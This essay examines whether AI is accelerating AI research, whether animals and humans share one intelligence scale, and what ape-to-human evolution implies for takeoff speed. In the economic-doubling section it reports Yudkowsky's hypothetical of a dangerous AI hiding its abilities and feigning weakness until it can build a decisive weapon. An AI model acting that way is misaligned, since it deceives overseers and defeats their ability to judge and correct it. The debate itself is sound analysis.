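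OpenAI says its gains in 2026 came mostly from long-term research and compute. This doesn't contradict METR, since the two companies may have improved for different reasons, and AI tools may have helped with the research that OpenAI credits. But it does show that a company can have a very good year without the feedback loop as the main cause, so a sudden improvement in benchmark scores isn't enough to conclude that AI is building AI.

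### Why a doubling needs much faster researchers

Cotra, who took no part in METR's study, considers it the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) infers from the doubling how much AI must be helping each researcher.

Capabilities come from training compute and better algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, better algorithms have to provide all the extra progress. Suppose algorithms used to provide 60 percent of overall progress. For the overall rate to double, their contribution has to rise from 0.6 to 1.6 times the old overall rate, which is about 2.7 times what they contributed before. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because AI may not have caused the whole acceleration.

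Labour is also only one input to better algorithms. Under the square-root formula, labour has to increase 4 to 9 times for algorithms to improve 2 to 3 times faster. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates roughly a tenfold increase in labour, which she calls very uncertain. She means that each researcher does ten days' work in a day, which is far more useful than having ten times as many employees who must coordinate with one another.

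The estimate is sensitive to the first step. With Epoch AI's older growth rates, fivefold a year for compute and 2.8-fold for algorithms, algorithms account for only 39 percent of progress on a logarithmic scale. The required factor is then about 3.6, and its square is nearly 13, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

Cotra notes that her figure fits surprisingly well with what Anthropic's staff say. In informal Slack polls, they reported being about 12 times as productive with the best internal model, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. But people voted with emoji reactions, and METR treats the result as very loose evidence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had already criticised an earlier, smaller claim of this kind, questioning exactly what staff were asked and how long they spent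 answering.

Answers also depend on whether people think about speed or value. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, participants said AI made them three times faster at the median, but raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. For example, someone who uses AI to make a chart they would never have bothered to make by hand has perhaps gained very little, even if making it by hand would have taken hours. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew of past studies in which people overestimated how much AI helped them.

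Records of code avoid the problem of self-reporting, but they don't measure research output directly. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. That needn't mean they did eight times as much research. If coding counts for a third of research work in a Cobb-Douglas function and nothing else changes, eight times the code doubles research output, since 8^(1/3) = 2. Kwa (2026) calculates that, if the code is as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output. He gives this as his personal opinion, and some of his colleagues at METR dispute it.

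Doubling labour falls far short of what Cotra needs. With equal weight on labour and experiments, it makes algorithms improve 1.41 times faster. If algorithms provide 60 percent of progress, the overall pace rises by only 25 percent. *My picture of the present in AI* similarly estimated in early 2026 that engineers worked 1.6 times faster but overall progress was only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster.

If AI can double the pace of progress only by speeding up researchers about tenfold, as Cotra argues, and the best evidence outside the polls shows a much smaller effect, AI may have caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks. But Kwa's figure is a lower bound from the second quarter, and Anthropic has had better models since. Most of the evidence that could settle this is in the redacted pages.

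### Will the acceleration compound?

Cotra warns that a naive extrapolation, in which each acceleration brings the next one sooner, leads to superintelligence within a year. Benjamin Todd reaches less extreme dates by extending Anthropic's internal measurements of how much research its Claude models lead. thezvi reports that Todd projects Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

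METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But it isn't confident in this conclusion, because it had changed its mind several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind the conclusion. Even if METR is right, its conclusion covers only the period to late 2027, and the limits on chips and electricity are likely to matter most from about 2028.

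AI still mainly assists human researchers. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though staff described "signs of life". Most of the speed-up could still be to come, since people are still involved and slow the work down. But AI could also have already taken over the easy part. Writing code for an experiment is well specified and quick to check, while choosing which experiment deserves thousands of chips for a month may take AI much longer to learn. As coding gets faster, choosing experiments takes up more of the remaining time, so further gains in coding speed help less and less.

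Under the model, if k is 1.2, Anthropic's pace should keep rising through 2027 even if compute grows no faster than before. If k is 1.6, the pace may rise for a while as AI takes over more of the labour, but it should then settle at a higher steady rate and fall back when compute growth slows. A single year's average of 1.9 is compatible with both cases. Cotra's one-year extrapolation assumes the first case, which METR's published evidence doesn't establish.

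## Can animals and humans be placed on one scale of general intelligence?

Astral Codex Ten describes an imaginary AI whose effective IQ climbs from 5 to 200. Measuring that climb would require a scale that covers minds far below and far above ours. IQ doesn't, because psychologists calculate it by comparing a person with other people of about the same age, so it makes no sense to give a mouse or a chimpanzee an IQ of 5. A scale that covered both animals and people would show how steadily intelligence grew during evolution, and AI systems might fit on it too. The obvious starting point is the g factor, the single statistical factor that accounts for much of the variation between individuals across many mental tests.

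### From test scores to g

In the early twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests have little in common. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, is more likely than average to be good at number puzzles. Psychologists measure this tendency with a correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together and 0 when they are unrelated. Full IQ tests typically combine 11 to 17 measures, which correlate positively with one another.

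Factor analysis looks for a hidden quantity that would best explain those correlations. In people, one factor, called g (for "general"), explains much of the variation in test scores. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, put its share at about half, while other researchers say about 40 percent. A test's correlation with the factor is called its loading.

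Such a share doesn't require strong correlations. Many animal researchers use a related method, principal component analysis. If n tests all correlate with one another by r, the share of the variation that the first component explains is

share = (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n.

If five tests all correlate with each other at 0.25, the first principal component explains 40 percent of their total variation, although each test accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in any other (0.25² ≈ 0.06). With five completely unrelated tests, it still explains 20 percent, because each test contributes a fifth of the total. In a small sample, chance correlations push that figure higher.

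Nobody has settled what g is. Flaim and Blaisdell describe one theory in which most tests draw on the same few processes, such as attention and working memory, and another in which a single weak process limits all the others.

### Why g can't compare a person with a pigeon

Factor analysis uses only the differences between individuals in a group, so it discards the group's average, which a comparison between pigeons and people requires. If every pigeon in an experiment became cleverer and got ten more answers right on every test, the averages would rise, but the birds would still differ from one another by the same amounts. The correlations, the g factor and each bird's score on it would therefore stay the same.

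An animal's score on the factor therefore measures where it falls among the animals tested, as *A Dopaminergic Gene Cluster in the Prefrontal Cortex Predicts Performance* explains for mice. If a mouse scores far above the mouse average and a person scores exactly at the human average, we can't infer from those scores which of them is more intelligent. We can't rank species by the strength of g either. A thousand identical copies of Einstein, for example, would have no g factor because they wouldn't differ.

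*The causes of variation in learning and behavior* (Sauce and Matzel, 2013) gives a medical example of the same distinction. Most mammals make their own vitamin C, but all humans carry a broken version of a gene needed for this. The broken gene is a necessary cause of scurvy, but because everyone has it, it doesn't explain why some people get scurvy and others don't. In the same way, an ability that all humans share and all chimpanzees lack can't show up in g, however important it is.

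Researchers could put people and pigeons into one analysis, but the resulting factor would depend on which animals they included and how many of each. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) point out in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* that this is especially awkward for AI, because someone can add many copies of one specialised program to the sample until the other systems look like outliers.

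### Do animals have a g factor of their own?

The most consistent evidence comes from mice. Sauce and Matzel describe an experiment in which 56 mice from a genetically varied strain learned five tasks: fear conditioning, avoiding a place, keeping track of their own path, telling odours apart and navigating by landmarks. Mice that learned one task quickly tended to learn the others quickly, and one factor explained 38 percent of the variation in their scores. Flaim and Blaisdell report 38 to 43 percent across several experiments with the same tasks. If those figures come from principal components, they imply average correlations between tasks of only 0.2 to 0.3.

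The mouse factor also predicted performance on other tasks, which is better evidence than the share of variation it explains. Mice that scored higher on the factor searched a branching maze more efficiently after learning it (a correlation of 0.60). They were also better at inferring that two unfamiliar objects belonged together (0.44).

Cotton-top tamarins, small South American monkeys, show a weaker pattern. *General Intelligence in Another Primate* (Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues, 2009) tested 22 of them on 11 tasks, including reaching around a transparent barrier and telling quantities apart. All the loadings were positive, but they ranged from 0.25 to 0.54, so the factor explained 6 to 29 percent of the variation in a task. When two monkeys were compared, the one with the higher estimated general ability did better 64.5 percent of the time. Because these estimates were fitted to the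 same data, they would beat guessing even if the scores were random. In 10,000 simulations with random scores, about 2 percent produced a better result than the real data.

Flaim and Blaisdell tested 22 pigeons on picture matching, adapting to reversed rules, short-term memory and reaction time. No correlation between different tasks remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and the analysis produced two components instead of one. When the researchers left out reaction time, all the remaining measures loaded positively on a first component that explained 44 to 45 percent of the variation, which they call "g-like". This is weaker evidence than the mouse result, although it looks as strong, because the first component would explain 25 percent even if the four measures were unrelated, and two of the four came from the same memory task. Picture matching also loaded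 mainly on a second component.

The choice of tasks can decide whether a factor appears. In *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*, van Horik, Langley and colleagues (2018) tested 31 pheasant chicks on nine tasks and found no significant factor. When they analysed every possible set of six tasks from the nine, 14 of the 84 sets produced a significant factor, which explained 28 to 35 percent of the variation, so a researcher who used only one of those 14 sets could have reported general intelligence in pheasants.

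Small samples and unreliable tests also make a real g factor hard to detect, so a negative result in 22 pigeons isn't strong evidence against one. A general factor seems likely in laboratory mice, but the case for one across animals is much weaker than for humans. Herrmann and colleagues found no single factor even in chimpanzees. In their test battery, spatial tasks formed one factor and a mixture of physical and social tasks formed another.

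### When species swap places

Researchers can give several species the same tests and compare their averages, instead of looking for g within each species. *A Modular Mind?* (Amici, Barney and colleagues, 2012) analysed results from a total of 99 chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas, orangutans, spider monkeys, capuchins and macaques. The 17 tasks covered memory, resisting an impulse, keeping track of which cup held food as the cups changed places, and choosing which cloth or string to pull to bring food closer.

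General differences between species explained 17 percent of the variation. Another 17 percent came from species being unusually good or bad at one kind of task, and the remaining 66 percent was error. Spider monkeys were by far the best at choosing cloths and strings, orangutans were unusually good at resisting impulses, and the great apes did not beat the monkeys overall. Amici and colleagues conclude that primate minds are at least partly modular, meaning that they have specialised abilities that evolved separately.

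If general and specialised abilities account equally for the differences between species, a species' standing in one kind of task correlates by about 0.5 with its standing in another. If those differences also follow a bell curve, two species picked at random would rank in the same order on both kinds of task two-thirds of the time. A single scale would therefore reflect real differences among these primates, but it would often rank two species wrongly on a particular ability.

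However, different experimenters tested different species, and four of the six experimenters worked on only one kind of task, so differences between experimenters may explain some of the apparent specialisation. When Amici and colleagues analysed only the three monkey species that the same person had tested, the specialised share was still 13 percent.

Deaner and colleagues had found a much more general pattern when they combined published studies of 24 primate genera (groups of closely related species). Amici and colleagues write that one factor explained about 85 percent of the variance, but Banerjee and colleagues say the 85 percent is how often the factor correctly predicted which of two genera would do better. That would be a much weaker result, because guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The choice of tasks may explain part of the disagreement with the seven-species study,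 since the studies Deaner and colleagues combined had almost no tests of impulse control but did include tool use, at which great apes excel.

### Toddlers, apes and ravens

In the best-known comparison with humans, made in 2007, Herrmann and colleagues gave 16 physical and social tasks to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-and-a-half-year-old children. According to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, the children and chimpanzees did about equally well on the physical tasks, but the children did far better on the social ones. If the children were simply further along a single scale of general intelligence, they should have led on both kinds of task.

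But the test compared children early in their development with chimpanzees that averaged ten years old, so it can't show where adult humans stand. The social tasks also involved a human experimenter, which may have helped the children. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) found that 18 macaques and baboons got results largely comparable with those of the apes, which makes the ranking harder to interpret.

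MacLean and colleagues tested far more species in 2014 (567 animals from 36 species), but on only two tasks. In one, an animal repeatedly found food in the same place and then watched someone move it elsewhere. In the other, it learned to take food from the open end of an opaque tube, and the experimenters then replaced the tube with a transparent one. An animal that reached straight for the visible food hit the side of the tube. According to *The comparative science of "self-control"*, absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success.

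That result doesn't extend well beyond monkeys and apes. *Self-control has a social role in primates* notes that MacLean and colleagues' analysis showed no significant link between self-control and brain size in other mammals. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* later reported that crows and ravens matched great apes at this kind of self-control despite having much smaller brains. These tests also measure only one narrow skill, so success at them is weak evidence of general intelligence in any species.

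Patterns across species may not hold among individuals of one species, either. MacLean and colleagues found that species with more varied diets had better self-control, but *Inhibitory control tests in non-human animals* cites a study in which the pheasants with the worst self-control had the most varied diets.

### Eyes, noses and hunger

An animal can fail a test for reasons unrelated to intelligence. In *Brain and Intelligence in Vertebrates* (1982), the psychologist Euan Macphail made the radical claim that experiments had shown no difference in intelligence, of degree or of kind, among vertebrates other than humans. A goldfish may do worse than a monkey because it sees the signals poorly, can't easily make the required movement or doesn't want the reward enough. Until experimenters ruled out such explanations, Macphail thought, they should assume that the two are equally intelligent.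 He made an exception for humans because of language.

If applied strictly, this standard is impossible to meet, because a critic can always suggest another difference in senses or motivation. But experimenters can vary the reward, the signals and how hungry the animals are. If the gap remains after many such changes, a difference in ability becomes the better explanation. Macphail starts by assuming that abilities are equal, and finding the evidence for differences inadequate doesn't prove that assumption.

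The problem he identified occurs even among animals of one species. Researchers test spatial memory with the Morris water maze, in which a mouse swims to a hidden platform. In one analysis that Sauce and Matzel discuss, memory explained only 13 percent of the differences between mice, while a tendency to swim along the wall explained 49 percent and passive floating 19 percent.

A task can also measure different things in different species. In one experiment, rats had to tell new odours from as many as 72 earlier ones, whereas people can keep only a handful of items in working memory. This doesn't show that rats have better minds, because they may not be using the same process as people, as Hernández-Orallo and colleagues note. Learning which of two signals brings food is related to the general factor in mice and birds, but an early study found no link between a similarly simple task and children's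 IQ. Flaim and Blaisdell suggest that such a task may be demanding for an animal that has never seen anything like it, while people have had years of practice at school.

### Measuring brains instead

Brain measurements don't depend on an animal's cooperation. But larger animals generally have larger brains, so in 1973 Harry Jerison proposed the encephalisation quotient (EQ), which compares a brain with the size expected for a mammal of that weight. With both masses in grams,

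EQ = brain mass / (0.12 × body mass^(2/3)).

A 65-kilogram person with a 1,350-gram brain has an encephalization quotient (EQ) of about 7. If that person gains 20 kilograms, the EQ drops to 5.8, although the person is no less intelligent. A three-kilogram capuchin monkey with a 70-gram brain has an EQ of about 2.8, slightly higher than that of a 45-kilogram chimpanzee with a 400-gram brain. Deaner and colleagues found that overall brain size predicts cognitive ability across non-human primates better than EQ does (*Overall Brain Size, and Not Encephalization Quotient, Best Predicts Cognitive Ability across Non-Human Primates*, 2007).

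Ranking animals by absolute brain size puts elephants and many whales above humans. Counting neurons seems more promising, because neurons do the processing and some brains pack them much more tightly than others. Olkowicz and colleagues found in 2016 that large parrots and members of the crow family have as many forebrain neurons as some monkeys with much bigger brains, which could help explain why these birds do so well on cognitive tests.

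But the result depends on which neurons researchers count. Suzana Herculano-Houzel estimates that an African elephant has 257 billion neurons and a human 86 billion, but nearly all the elephant's are in the cerebellum, a region best known for coordinating movement. In the cerebral cortex, humans have about 16 billion neurons and elephants about 6 billion. However, Mortensen and colleagues (2014) estimated that a long-finned pilot whale has 37 billion neurons in its neocortex.

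To use neuron counts as a scale, researchers would need a reason for choosing one brain region over another and evidence that equal counts give equal abilities in birds, whales and primates. Even then, the count would leave out how the neurons connect and what the animal has learned. A newborn baby has nearly all the neurons its cortex will ever have, so a count of cortical neurons would barely distinguish it from an adult.

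### A score over every possible task

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter avoided biology altogether in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent π, which could be an animal or a program, acts in an environment μ and receives rewards. Its universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum covers every computable environment whose total reward can't exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. An environment that needs 10 bits has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that needs 20 bits about one in a million. Simple environments therefore count most, but an agent also has to do well in many others to approach the maximum.

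Nobody can calculate this score. Confirming that a program is the shortest would require knowing what every shorter program produces, but some of those never finish, and no general method can identify them all. Researchers can approximate the measure by testing agents on a random sample of short programs with a time limit.

A harder problem is that program length depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, but a difference of just 20 bits changes an environment's weight about a millionfold. Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that some choices of language give even a useless agent a score close to the maximum. To build a usable scale, researchers would need a good reason to prefer one language. They would also need a way to present abstract environments to a crow, and its senses and motivation would again affect the result.

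Tests built from first principles can give odd results. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues reanalysed one that compared people with programs using Q-learning, a simple method for learning from rewards. People and Q-learning programs had similar capability on that test, though the programs can't do most of what people can.

### Separating how high from how evenly

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues propose measuring capability separately from generality, which is how evenly an agent's competence is spread over different kinds of task. They start with the difficulty h of each task and the agent's success rate ψ(h) at that difficulty. Capability Ψ is the area under this curve. They then calculate

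M = ∫ h × ψ(h) dh, spread = √(2M − Ψ²), and generality = 1 / spread.

An agent that solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it has zero spread and infinite generality. If it fails some easy tasks and solves harder ones, it must be weak at some kind of task, and its spread rises. The researchers also use a normalised version of generality, which runs from −1 to 1, to keep the numbers finite. The table shows three invented agents on tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10.

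| What the agent solves | Capability | Spread | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to 5, nothing harder | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Only tasks harder than 5 | 5 | 7.1 | −1 |

Unlike g, these numbers can describe a single individual. Among 496 people who solved mazes, no single factor explained more than 12.3 percent of the variation, but some individuals were very general. On letter-sequence puzzles, two programs that relied on arithmetic patterns scored highly for capability but were less general than most of the 48 people tested. The programs solved some hard sequences but missed easy ones that followed a different pattern.

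The metric can serve as a common scale only if difficulty means the same thing for every species and task. Tracking a faint scent is easy for a dog and nearly impossible for a person. Researchers can measure difficulty by how often other agents fail, but then the score again depends on the population tested. They can also base it on the task itself, for example by counting the odours a rat has to remember, but ten odours and ten letters may not be equally hard to remember.

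Even within one task, the choice of difficulty measure can change which program ranks as most capable. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs that identify iris species from flower measurements. The most capable was a neural network under one measure of difficulty and a linear discriminant, a much simpler method, under another. The researchers think a universal measure of difficulty may be possible, but they don't have one yet.

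### Could the quantity exist without a scale?

General intelligence could be real even though we have no good scale for it. People knew that fire was hotter than ice long before they had thermometers, and early thermometers filled with different liquids disagreed about the temperatures in between. Physicists eventually resolved the disagreement with a theory of heat that didn't depend on any particular liquid. Intelligence researchers have no comparable theory, so they can't tell which of their measures is wrong.

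Changes in how species rank from one task to another are a more serious problem, because better measurement may not remove them. If spider monkeys really are better than orangutans at one kind of task and worse at another, their overall ranking depends on how much weight each task gets. Researchers can choose weights and calculate an average, but other reasonable weights would give a different order. The choice hardly matters when comparing adult humans with chimpanzees, because humans do better across such a wide range of learning, planning and communication that only very strange weights would put chimpanzees ahead. But there may be no fact about whether ravens or monkeys are more intelligent overall.

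A smooth scale also needs meaningful distances between its scores. Even if everyone agreed that mice, chimpanzees and humans belong in that order, the scores 1, 2 and 3 would fit it as well as 1, 2 and 1,000. The step from chimpanzees to humans is the same size as the step from mice to chimpanzees in the first set, but 998 times as large in the second. The animal evidence doesn't favour either set, so anyone who calls the step from apes to humans a jump needs to specify what they are measuring.

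## What does the evolution of human intelligence imply for AI trends?

The step from apes to humans is Yudkowsky's main example of steady progress that ends in a sudden change. No agreed scale of intelligence covers both, so he compares their brains, which scientists can measure, with what each has achieved.

### From apes to spacecraft

As Astral Codex Ten presents it, the argument goes roughly like this:

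1. For hundreds of millions of years, evolution gradually produced animals with bigger and better brains.
2. Most of these improvements had modest effects, such as a better memory or a few more instincts.
3. Between apes and humans, a similar improvement led to language, mathematics, guns and spacecraft.
4. AI developers also keep enlarging their models. GPT-3 had about 100 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as GPT-2. Most increases like this may bring modest gains, and then one may transform the world.

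An observer who plotted the brain sizes of apes seven million years ago might have predicted the brain sizes of later apes fairly well by extending the line, but would have had no reason to predict farming or rockets. In *Humans evolved through culture more than biology*, the biologist Jonathan Loh illustrates how large the change was. The world's 8.3 billion people weigh about 400 million tonnes, while all wild mammals weigh about 60 million tonnes. Millions of years ago, our ancestors were so rare that they left few fossils compared with other mammals.

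Yudkowsky also claims that big advances often need a missing idea, not just more of the same. The Wright brothers, for example, didn't succeed by building a plane with four times the wingspan of the last failure. If human brains also contained some new design feature, brain size was the wrong thing to plot, and human evolution shows little about what happens when developers only make the same kind of model bigger.

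The example also has two weaknesses whichever version he means. The jump happened only once, so it shows that such a jump is possible but not how often to expect one. The gap between chimpanzees and humans also looks especially wide today because every species in between is extinct. One of those species, *Homo erectus*, probably had some language but no mathematics, and it spread across most of Africa, Europe and Asia without dominating them as we do.

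### Did neuron numbers grow as smoothly as he needs?

According to Astral Codex Ten, neuron counts roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans. The first increase made little practical difference, but the second let humans change the planet.

Published counts come close to this. Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues, who also counted the neurons in human brains, found about 6.4 billion in a rhesus macaque's brain. Chimpanzees have about 28 billion, according to an estimate based on brain size. The cortex figure for chimpanzees is double the count from a single hemisphere.

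| | Macaque | Chimpanzee | Human | Macaque to chimpanzee | Chimpanzee to human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 6.4 billion | 28 billion | 86 billion | 4.4-fold | 3.1-fold |
| Cerebral cortex | 1.7 billion | 7.4 billion | 16 billion | 4.4-fold | 2.2-fold |

So the increase from chimpanzees to humans was smaller than Yudkowsky's argument assumes. This strengthens his argument, because a smaller change in the input came before a much larger change in the results. The chimpanzee figures are rough, but they would have to be badly wrong to reverse this conclusion.

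The timing of brain growth supports his argument less. Three million years ago, our ancestors had brains not much bigger than a chimpanzee's. Brain size then roughly tripled, with most of the growth in the last two million years. On a logarithmic chart, the line for our ancestors would bend upwards well before farming began. A careful observer could have noticed the unusual growth, but not where it would lead.

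Astral Codex Ten also converts evolutionary time into AI time, a comparison it calls very forced. If evolution's relevant history began 500 million years ago and AI's began in 1955, the seven million years between apes and humans correspond to about one year of AI research. The result depends almost entirely on the starting point. If we start with the first primates, about 65 million years ago, the same seven million years correspond to nearly eight years.

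### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano admits that the example is awkward for him. He replies that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing in a forest, not for skill at technology or science. An ape that was slightly better at physics would have gained almost nothing, so simple changes that would have made apes much better at inventing things could go unused for millions of years. When our ancestors started living in a way that rewarded such abilities, those changes evolved quickly.

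Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that designs brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. On the day it hires salespeople, its sales go from almost nothing to millions. The jump is so large only because the company neglected something obvious for years.

Unlike evolution, AI companies try to make their products useful. If a trivial change would make a product ten times better, some developer will probably find it and sell the result. Christiano therefore expects useful abilities to improve gradually. He also argues that new methods usually start out worse than existing ones, and that in a large field people notice and invest in them well before they become dominant.

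Yudkowsky answers that chimpanzees lacked generality itself and had no hidden talent for engineering. Building a nuclear plant takes physics, chemistry, metallurgy and many other subjects that no animal ever needed, and evolution couldn't have selected for skill in each one separately. Brains that evolved to chip hand axes and outwit other people turned out to work for all of them. This change took a fairly short time and few new genes, so Yudkowsky concludes that there are designs in which a small modification lets a mind work in many new fields at once.

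Christiano's reply doesn't refute that conclusion, because it explains why evolution took so long to find such a modification but doesn't show that developers will never come across one. But Yudkowsky concedes that the curve should look somewhat different when people deliberately aim for generality.

The two sides mainly disagree about whether partial generality exists and is worth paying for. If a system with half of human generality can earn billions, developers will build it first and the world will get a warning. If such a system is nearly worthless, developers may go from toy systems to overwhelmingly powerful ones with little in between. Chimpanzees suggest that a less general mind can be nearly useless for technology, but nobody has ever selected them for engineering ability. On balance, the example deserves only modest weight, and Astral Codex Ten reaches a similar conclusion after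 considering both sides.

### Culture and language

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who also debated Yudkowsky in 2021, has raised another explanation for the human advantage, that language lets people learn from one another. Chimpanzees can learn a trick from another chimpanzee only by watching and copying, whereas a person can explain it to people who will improve it and teach it to their children. After a few hundred generations, an ordinary person knows far more than any individual could discover alone.

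Loh similarly argues that passing on culture, not just having a large brain, made humans dominant, and that intelligence was more a side effect than the cause.

The timing of human history supports them. People with brains about as large as ours lived for roughly 200,000 years before anyone farmed. The population has grown from perhaps a few million when farming began, around 12,000 years ago, to more than 8 billion now. Brains didn't grow during that time, so most of the jump from stone tools to spacecraft must have come from accumulated knowledge and larger populations. Yudkowsky can fairly reply that only a brain with the right abilities could start this process, since chimpanzees have had just as long and haven't done it.

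This explanation gives one reason to expect AI progress to slow and another to expect it to speed up. Language models learn from text that people have already written, so they begin with much of what human culture took thousands of years to build, and they can't get that boost a second time. But AI systems might cross a similar threshold if they became able to build on one another's discoveries without people, and a chart of model size wouldn't show where that threshold is. They would pass on those discoveries far faster than humans do, because developers can copy a trained model exactly, while people have to teach every child from scratch.

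### An ability that triples every year

Astral Codex Ten imagines an AI with an effective IQ that people can measure only vaguely, and that starts at 0.1 and triples every year. The essay's example scores are rounded and don't all belong to the same series, so the table uses scores recalculated from the starting value. It also includes two invented sets of tasks to show how much the effect depends on what the tasks require.

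| Year | Ability | Share of tasks done if most require about 100 | Share done if requirements are spread out evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0% | 14% |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0% | 29% |
| 3 | 2.7 | 0% | 43% |
| 4 | 8.1 | 0% | 57% |
| 5 | 24.3 | 0% | 71% |
| 6 | 72.9 | 4% | 86% |
| 7 | 218.7 | 100% | 100% |

In the third column, the ability the tasks require follows the same bell curve as human IQ, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The AI takes over only 4 percent of the tasks in the first six years and the rest in the seventh, although its ability triples every year. In the last column, as many tasks require an ability between 0.1 and 0.3 as between 24.3 and 72.9, and the AI takes over another seventh of the tasks each year.

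Even in the sudden case, ability takes just under seven months to rise from 70 to 130, and over that period the share of tasks done rises from about 2 to 98 percent. Yearly tests would make this look like a single jump, but monthly tests would show a steep rise.

The more realistic column probably depends on the type of work. People designed most jobs for adults of roughly ordinary ability, so the requirements of whole jobs may cluster closely. But software tasks come in every length from seconds to months, which is one reason METR's time horizon could rise so steadily.

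One recent benchmark looks more like the clustered case. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports figures that Christiano cited from a Center for AI Safety test, in which AI systems attempt freelance jobs of about ten hours. A year ago they completed fewer than 2 percent acceptably, and now they complete about 40 percent. If the scores follow the S-shaped formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index with a slope of 1, going from 2 to 40 percent takes a gain of about 3.5 units of capability. The same gain a year earlier would have raised the score from 0.06 to 2 percent, and hardly anyone would have noticed. Another year of equal progress would bring it to about 96 percent. This example shows how steady progress can look like a breakthrough, but it is not a forecast, since nobody knows the right slope for this test.

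AI's ability can therefore rise in a straight line on a chart while what it can do for people changes suddenly. A straight line for some other quantity, such as parameters or neurons, is even weaker evidence of smooth effects, because the link between that quantity and ability may change. These two points are enough for Yudkowsky to show that smooth charts don't guarantee smooth effects. To show that a jump is likely, he also needs evidence that many important tasks require about the same level of ability, and comparing humans with apes can't provide much of that.

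### Doubling the world economy

Christiano's test is whether world output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. This test avoids the problem of units because economists already measure output in money. He also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

Output that doubles in 25 years, as it does now, grows about 2.8 percent a year. To double in four years it has to grow about 19 percent a year, and to double in one year, 100 percent. Suppose growth went from 3 percent to 6, 12, 24, 48 and then 100 percent in successive years. The four years before the last one would multiply output by

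1.06 × 1.12 × 1.24 × 1.48 ≈ 2.18,

so Christiano would be right, even though the economy went from ordinary growth to doubling every year in only five years. If growth stayed at 3 percent until the year before it reached 100 percent, the previous four years would add only about 13 percent and he would be wrong. He wasn't certain of his prediction, and according to Astral Codex Ten he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

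Yudkowsky objects that economic output might not reflect the change at all. Governments can keep a useful product off the market for years, and he has said seriously that AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy a self-driving car. He also thinks a dangerous AI might hide its abilities. If its IQ were 200 and doubled every six months, and it needed 800 to build a decisive weapon, it could pretend to be weak for a year, during which growth would look disappointing. In 2021 he expected the economy to keep growing about 5 percent a year until AI abruptly ended it.

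These are good reasons to doubt that the test measures AI ability, and they also make it harder to learn anything from the result. If slow regulation keeps output from ever doubling in four years, Christiano loses his bet, but AI research may still have progressed as gradually as he expected.

### What has happened since 2021

Progress in AI has mostly followed the path Christiano described. Developers have sold a long series of partly general systems, each somewhat better than the last, and both the time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen without a huge leap at any single model. In 2021, Yudkowsky saw no reason to assume that the first systems to arrive would have most of the generality of human intelligence but only a small part of its practical effect. Today's models fit that description fairly well. AI has also become moderately good at speeding up AI research before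 it could take over the work. Christiano predicted this in the same debate, arguing that AI would be mediocre at improving itself before it was great at it.

He was much less successful at predicting the speed. "Things have moved way faster than I anticipated," he says in the interview discussed in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). He told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Paul Christiano* (2026), that there is about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. In his Toronto lectures the same month, he put the chance of a sustained acceleration at about two thirds, up from 50 percent two months earlier, but said the data behind it deserved little confidence.

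METR's report on Anthropic and the performance of AI on research in mathematics and computer science changed his mind. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his claim that AI brought more progress in mathematics in October than the previous decade had. This is a judgement, since there is no standard unit of mathematical progress. If it is even roughly right, it is the best recent example for Yudkowsky's side. Christiano's explanation for the apes, that nobody was selecting for the ability, doesn't apply here because developers had been training models on mathematics for years.

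A threshold could explain why the useful output came in a burst. A model slightly worse than the best mathematicians at a type of problem may produce no new theorems of that type, while a slightly better model can produce many, because its developer can run copies on hundreds of problems at once. There was some warning, since the models had already improved visibly on easier problems.

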